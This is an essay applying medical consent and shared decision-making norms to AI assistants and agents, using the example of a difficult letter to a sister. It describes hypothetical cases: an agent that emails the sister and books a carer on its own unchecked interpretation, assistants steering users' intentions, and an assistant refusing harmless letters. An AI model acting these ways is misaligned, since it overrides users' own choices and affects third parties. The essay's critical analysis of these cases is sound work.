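The experiment needs several hundred people who each have a difficult message to write to a relative. Everyone sends the assistant the same sort of vague request. The assistant's first draft follows a randomly chosen reading, and people can then revise it or start again, with as much help as they like. At the end, raters who don't know which draft each person saw sort the final letters by purpose. The results might look like this, with invented figures for 100 people in each group:

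| First draft | Final letter asks for help | Final letter complains | Final letter proposes a care home | Users who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for help | 70 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Complaint | 40 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Care-home proposal | 40 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Approval ratings are identical in all three groups, so a developer who looked only at them would see no problem. But each kind of letter is 30 percentage points more common among people who saw it first. At least 30 in every 100 people would have ended up with a different kind of letter if the assistant had started from another interpretation of the request.

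The researchers could find out who those people are by asking beforehand how settled each person's intention is, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect appears only in people with low scores, the drafts are shaping intentions that weren't yet settled. If it also appears in people with high scores, the drafts are overriding intentions that already existed, which is worse. Asking the question might prompt people to make up their minds, so the researchers should ask only half of them and check whether the effect is smaller in that half.

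The researchers could then apply the checks used for decision aids. A week later, before anyone sends a letter, each person would see short versions of all three, choose again and explain why. If many people switched, that would mean the first draft's influence was shallow and a simple pause could undo much of it. If few switched, the result would be harder to interpret, because the draft might have helped people find something they meant, or they might just have grown used to it. Waiting also protects the relatives from receiving a complaint only because of random assignment.

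A small gap between the groups would not rule out steering, because the assistant might persuade everyone to ask for help, whatever the first draft said, and the three rows would then look alike. The experiment therefore needs another group, who write down what they want to say without any assistant. Suppose 40 in 100 of them want to ask for help, compared with 80 in 100 in every group that used the assistant. The researchers would then have to look at people's reasons to tell whether the assistant had steered or supported them, the same question that Allen and colleagues raise.

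## Differences between a clinician and an assistant

Even an assistant that did well in such an experiment would not be in a doctor's position. The norms of shared decision-making developed for doctors, who hold a licence, can see the patient's face, and have to wait for her consent, and some of those norms may depend on these facts.

### The doctor's duty to disclose

The leading British case on what doctors must tell patients is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician knew this but did not tell her, and had a policy of not mentioning the risk because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries.

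Under the older test, a doctor who withheld a risk had done nothing wrong if a responsible body of doctors would have withheld it too. The court rejected that test for disclosure. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of reasonable alternatives and of any material risk in the treatment they recommend. A risk is material if either

- a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or
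- the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

The probability of a risk doesn't by itself determine whether a doctor must disclose it. The second part of the test comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye, so a risk of blindness in the other mattered far more to her than it would to most people. A doctor can't meet the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or getting her signature on a form. The doctor may withhold the risks if she makes it clear that she doesn't want to discuss them, if telling her would seriously harm her health, or if she needs urgent treatment and can't make a decision.

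The test would work well for the letter to a sister. If the user has mentioned that she and her sister stopped speaking for a year over their father's will, the assistant should warn her that a line about money could start another quarrel, even though many people would see no danger in it.

### What binds an assistant's provider

The main European rules don't seem to impose any such duty on the company behind a general assistant. Under the EU's AI Act, chatbots face mainly transparency duties, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. A new EU directive on product liability goes further for injuries. From 9 December 2026, the directive treats software and AI systems as products, so an injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that anyone was careless, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The damage can include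 medically recognised psychological harm, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), but not lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A letter that only ended a friendship between sisters would be unlikely to qualify.

*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal, but others disagree, as *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports.

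OpenAI is arguing in US courts against treating ChatGPT like a product or a therapist. In October 2026, it told a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A month later, it told a California court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's violent threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Both arguments concern mass shootings, and either could be right. But if courts accepted both, people harmed after using an assistant would lose two of the main ways to hold its provider responsible.

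The Montgomery case is evidence that professional guidance alone doesn't ensure that doctors involve patients. At the time of the birth, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, already described a partnership with patients, but the obstetrician still withheld the risk. The judges thought a legal duty was necessary so that doctors who were hurried, or less inclined to talk, would have the discussion. This weakens the argument that developers' published rules could be enough for AI assistants because good doctors involve patients out of respect for professional guidance, not fear of a lawsuit.

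In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), who work at Google and Google DeepMind, distinguish trust in someone's motives from confidence in the system around them. A patient who has never met her surgeon can't judge his motives, but she can have confidence in him because of his certificates and the laws that apply to him. For assistants, the researchers want evidence from the design, the developer's practices and outside bodies. Until the evidence from outside bodies is stronger, a developer can adopt the Montgomery test as a rule for its assistant, but users can't rely on it as patients can.

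### Who knows what

Shared decision-making assumes that the doctor knows medicine and the patient knows her life. The UK Supreme Court clarified the doctor's role in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains that the old professional test still determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention. Doctors therefore choose which treatments to offer, within limits that their profession accepts, and the patient decides which of the treatments' risks to take.

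No profession decides which options are acceptable for a user's letter about her mother's care. The user knows what her sister is like and what counts as fair in their family, while the assistant has only what she has typed. A surgeon can leave a useless operation off the list of options, but the assistant has no similar basis for leaving out the complaint.

The assistant still has some expertise. It may know how respite care works, or that "you always" tends to start an argument. So the division of knowledge applies to facts and wording, but not to what the user wants from her sister. She is the only authority on that, though she may not have the answer yet. The assistant can ask her but has no knowledge of its own to contribute.

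A user can leave that part to the assistant without noticing. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. Their example is a man drawing a robot. He can explain every line he draws, but when an AI tool shades the arm, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way. Suppose the sister calls and asks, "What did you mean, I've stepped back?" If the user has to reread her own letter to find out, the assistant has supplied a meaning that should have come from her.

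A patient can't explain how her surgeon stitched the wound, but she has left that to someone who can. Zhang and Varshney call this epistemic deferment. It makes sense for stitches or the rules on care home fees, but not for her own reasons for writing to her sister.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points to another difficulty: AI systems give few signs of failure. A radiologist can see when a patient moves during a scan and will stop it. But a letter written by an assistant reads just as smoothly when the assistant has guessed the user's motive wrongly. Nothing would alert the user to an invented feeling, though she would catch an invented fact about her mother.

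They also worry that people lose skills they hand over. In one study they describe, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, and their feedback got worse when the researchers took it away. The researchers didn't look at long-term effects. Allen and colleagues compare such fears with Socrates' complaint that writing would ruin people's memories. They argue that writing was worth the loss and that help from a language model may be too. The comparison is convincing for explaining an operation in plain words, but less so for telling a sister something difficult, because the user will have to do that again on the phone, without the tool.

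### Whether an assistant has a share in the decision

Charles and colleagues define a decision as shared only if doctor and patient agree on the treatment. The doctor's agreement matters because he has to carry out the plan and is accountable for it. The GMC's *Decision making and consent* requires him to respect a patient's choice even if he considers it unwise. But if she asks for a treatment and he explores her reasons and still thinks it wouldn't serve her needs, he should not provide it. He then has to explain why, discuss other options and mention her right to a second opinion.

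Zhang and Varshney deny that an AI system can have such a share. A playwright and an actor can put on a play together because each knows what they are doing and knows that the other knows it. An AI tool that recites the lines lacks this awareness, they argue, so the playwright is working alone. They conclude that people should keep the authority in these relationships. Their argument depends on the claim that AI systems are not conscious, for which they offer little defense, and someone who rejected that claim could also reject the conclusion.

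A simpler argument doesn't depend on that question. The assistant won't be there when the sisters next meet at Christmas, and it has no life that the letter could make better or worse, so it has no stake to weigh against the user's.

Assistants rightly refuse some requests. If a user wanted a letter threatening to hurt her sister, the provider would be right to have its product decline. But that refusal protects the sister, whereas a doctor may also decline an operation because it is bad for the patient who wants it. The doctor is also often the only person who can perform the operation. An assistant that refused to write an angry but harmless letter would achieve little, since the user can write it herself, and it would be overruling her on a matter she understands better. It can reasonably warn her once that the letter may go badly and explain why. An assistant therefore shares the doctor's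 duty to explain an objection, but it and the user don't have to agree before it helps.

Patients sometimes ask the doctor to choose. The GMC's *Decision making and consent* says that nobody else can decide for an adult who has the capacity to do so, and that the patient needs some basic information before treatment, usually what the options are and what each is meant to achieve. This is stricter than the President's Commission, which let patients knowingly hand over the decision. The looser rule seems enough for a letter. If the user writes "you pick", the assistant can pick and tell the user what it chose, for example "I've asked for help and left out the care home."

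### Noticing hesitation and meeting again

A doctor may notice that a patient says yes while looking at the floor. Text-based models can't see when someone is distressed or confused, which Allen and colleagues list among the models' main weaknesses. An assistant doesn't even see a sentence that the user typed and then deleted. The doctor may also meet the patient again and ask whether she still feels the same.

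That describes only some of the assistants people now use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can keep details from one conversation to the next, and people can talk to them aloud. Speech can include pauses or a shaking voice, but an assistant may not interpret them well. Noticing distress helps only if the assistant then slows down or suggests talking to someone.

Doctors also miss a great deal. The urologists in Scherr's study saw the men in person but rarely asked how important sex was to them. Patients hold things back, too, partly because they don't want to waste a doctor's time with questions they think are trivial. Allen and colleagues suggest that some would say more to a language model because it feels private and nobody is waiting. The clinician's advantage is therefore smaller than it first appears, and a patient who prefers to write things down late at night may be better off with the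 assistant.

Memory brings a new risk that a system will replace what a patient says now with what it infers from her records and past choices. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*. They cite a review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values, in which many systems predicted patients' preferences but few helped patients think about them. They want a system to follow a prediction with a question whenever the patient can answer one.

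Suppose the user complained bitterly about her sister in March and asks for help with the letter in October. An assistant that remembers March drafts an angry letter, which may no longer suit how she feels. A friend might make the same mistake, but the user could see from his face that he was thinking of the row in spring. The assistant should tell her what it is relying on by asking, "In March you felt she'd left everything to you. Is that still how it is?" Asking this lets the assistant's memory partly replace a second appointment.

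### Acting on an interpretation

In medicine, consent comes between the decision and the treatment. A surgeon can misunderstand what a patient wants, but he has to tell her his plan before he operates, and she can stop him.

An assistant that only writes drafts leaves a similar gap, because the user still has to send the letter. An agent, which carries out tasks on its own, may not leave one. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI was starting to roll out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Suppose a user tells an agent to "sort out the weekends with my sister". The agent takes this to mean asking the sister for help, so it emails her a list of dates and books a carer for the rest. The user doesn't find out how the agent interpreted her request until her sister replies.

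An agent that asked permission for every step would be useless, and medicine doesn't require that either. A patient who holds out her arm for a blood test has consented without a discussion. Most of what an agent does is also easier to undo than surgery. The need to ask seems to depend on whether a step is hard to reverse and whether it affects other people. On both counts, sending the email is closer to surgery than to a blood test, because it can't be taken back once it has been read and the recipient never asked the agent for anything.

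The Montgomery judgment also suggests what the agent should ask. "Send this email to Anna?" is like a consent form, because it gets the user's agreement without checking that she knows what she is agreeing to. Allen and colleagues expect that patients might click through a language model's consent process as they do terms and conditions. A better question would state the interpretation: "This asks Anna to take two weekends a month and doesn't mention the care home. Shall I send it?" Buijsman and colleagues recommend well-chosen friction of this kind to protect people's values. An agent could also offer to hold the angriest letters until morning.

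Agents also pass work to other agents, and may leave out that the request was unclear. A user may never have said whether she wanted help or an apology, but the second agent receives only "email Anna about weekends". The MDU, which advises and defends doctors, explains in *The GMC has updated its guidance on consent* that a doctor can delegate parts of the consent process, such as giving the patient information, but remains responsible for making sure that the patient's consent is informed. Developers could likewise make the agent that talks to the user responsible for checking with her before any other agent contacts her sister Anna.

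The user may bear the loss if something goes wrong. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers with the losses their AI agents cause. Consent before action may be the clinical norm that suits assistants best, and it matters more as assistants do more without supervision.

### One habit, many users

Suppose a surgeon always mentions the quick relief from surgery first, and this moves 5 in every 100 undecided patients from medication to surgery. If he sees 200 undecided patients a year, his habit changes 10 treatments. An assistant with the same habit and a million undecided users would change 50,000.

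The assistant's habit would be much easier to find, though. If half of undecided patients choose surgery when relief comes second and 55% when it comes first, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The figure 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The surgeon would need 3,120 patients, or almost 16 years. He would also have to vary his wording at random and change nothing else in that time. A developer with a million such users could finish the test in days, then correct the habit for everyone.

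Allen and colleagues make this argument without the arithmetic. They compare a doctor's framing, which is hard to study or change, with a model's, which people can record and adjust. They also think people can trace a model's recommendations in a way they can't trace human thinking. That seems too optimistic, because Buijsman and colleagues describe neural networks as opaque, since nobody currently knows why they produce a given output. An auditor can establish that a model mentions pain first, and that this sways people, without learning why the model mentions it first.

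A mistaken correction to an assistant can reach every user overnight, whereas one surgeon's bad idea usually affects only one hospital. The difference could still favour the assistant, because experiments to test whether a doctor steers his patients are mostly impractical, while a developer can run similar ones on an assistant and has little excuse not to.

### Health assistants and the consultation

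The two roles overlap when people ask an assistant about their health. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care, not replace it. That same month, Anthropic announced a way for some American subscribers to connect their health records to Claude.

Users may not limit an assistant to a supporting role. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a lawsuit by a man who says ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. If these allegations are true, the spiritual guidance is as worrying as the errors, because people find it harder to doubt advice expressed in terms of their own values.

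Writers who expect a doctor to be present disagree about how much the AI should do. As'ad, Faran and Joharji (2025), in *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)*, are hopeful. They propose a three-way conversation in which the system explains why a treatment is relevant to this patient, while the doctor and patient decide. They illustrate the proposal with an invented stroke case. In one of their examples, a patient says she is worried about surgery, and the system rearranges the comparison to emphasise the alternatives. They present this as responsiveness, but it could easily steer her, because a passing worry would bias the comparison against surgery before anyone had asked how serious it was.

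Di Palma and colleagues also describe a three-way relationship, but they insist that the AI is not an equal moral partner in it. It can still change what doctor and patient see and how certain it looks. They propose that people ask five things about any decision made with AI:

- how the system influenced the recommendation
- how someone checked its output
- whose preferences counted
- what will happen about the remaining uncertainty
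- who is responsible for the follow-up.

The list comes from 21 sources that one researcher coded, and nobody has yet tested whether using it improves decisions.

Their advice for a doctor whose patient brings in an AI's recommendation is more immediately useful. The doctor should ask what the patient typed, read the whole answer, and ask what convinced or worried her. He should then check the recommendation against his own findings and ask about her priorities. He shouldn't rely on the assistant to check itself. In a test of ten language models that Di Palma and colleagues cite, asking "Are you sure?" made the diagnoses less accurate overall, because the models abandoned more right answers than wrong ones.

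The same conversation could reveal where a preference came from. Suppose a woman with a slipped disc tells her surgeon that she is "someone who values independence over comfort". She may have thought so for years, or an assistant may have suggested the phrase the night before. The surgeon can ask when she began to see herself that way and what independence would mean in the month after an operation.
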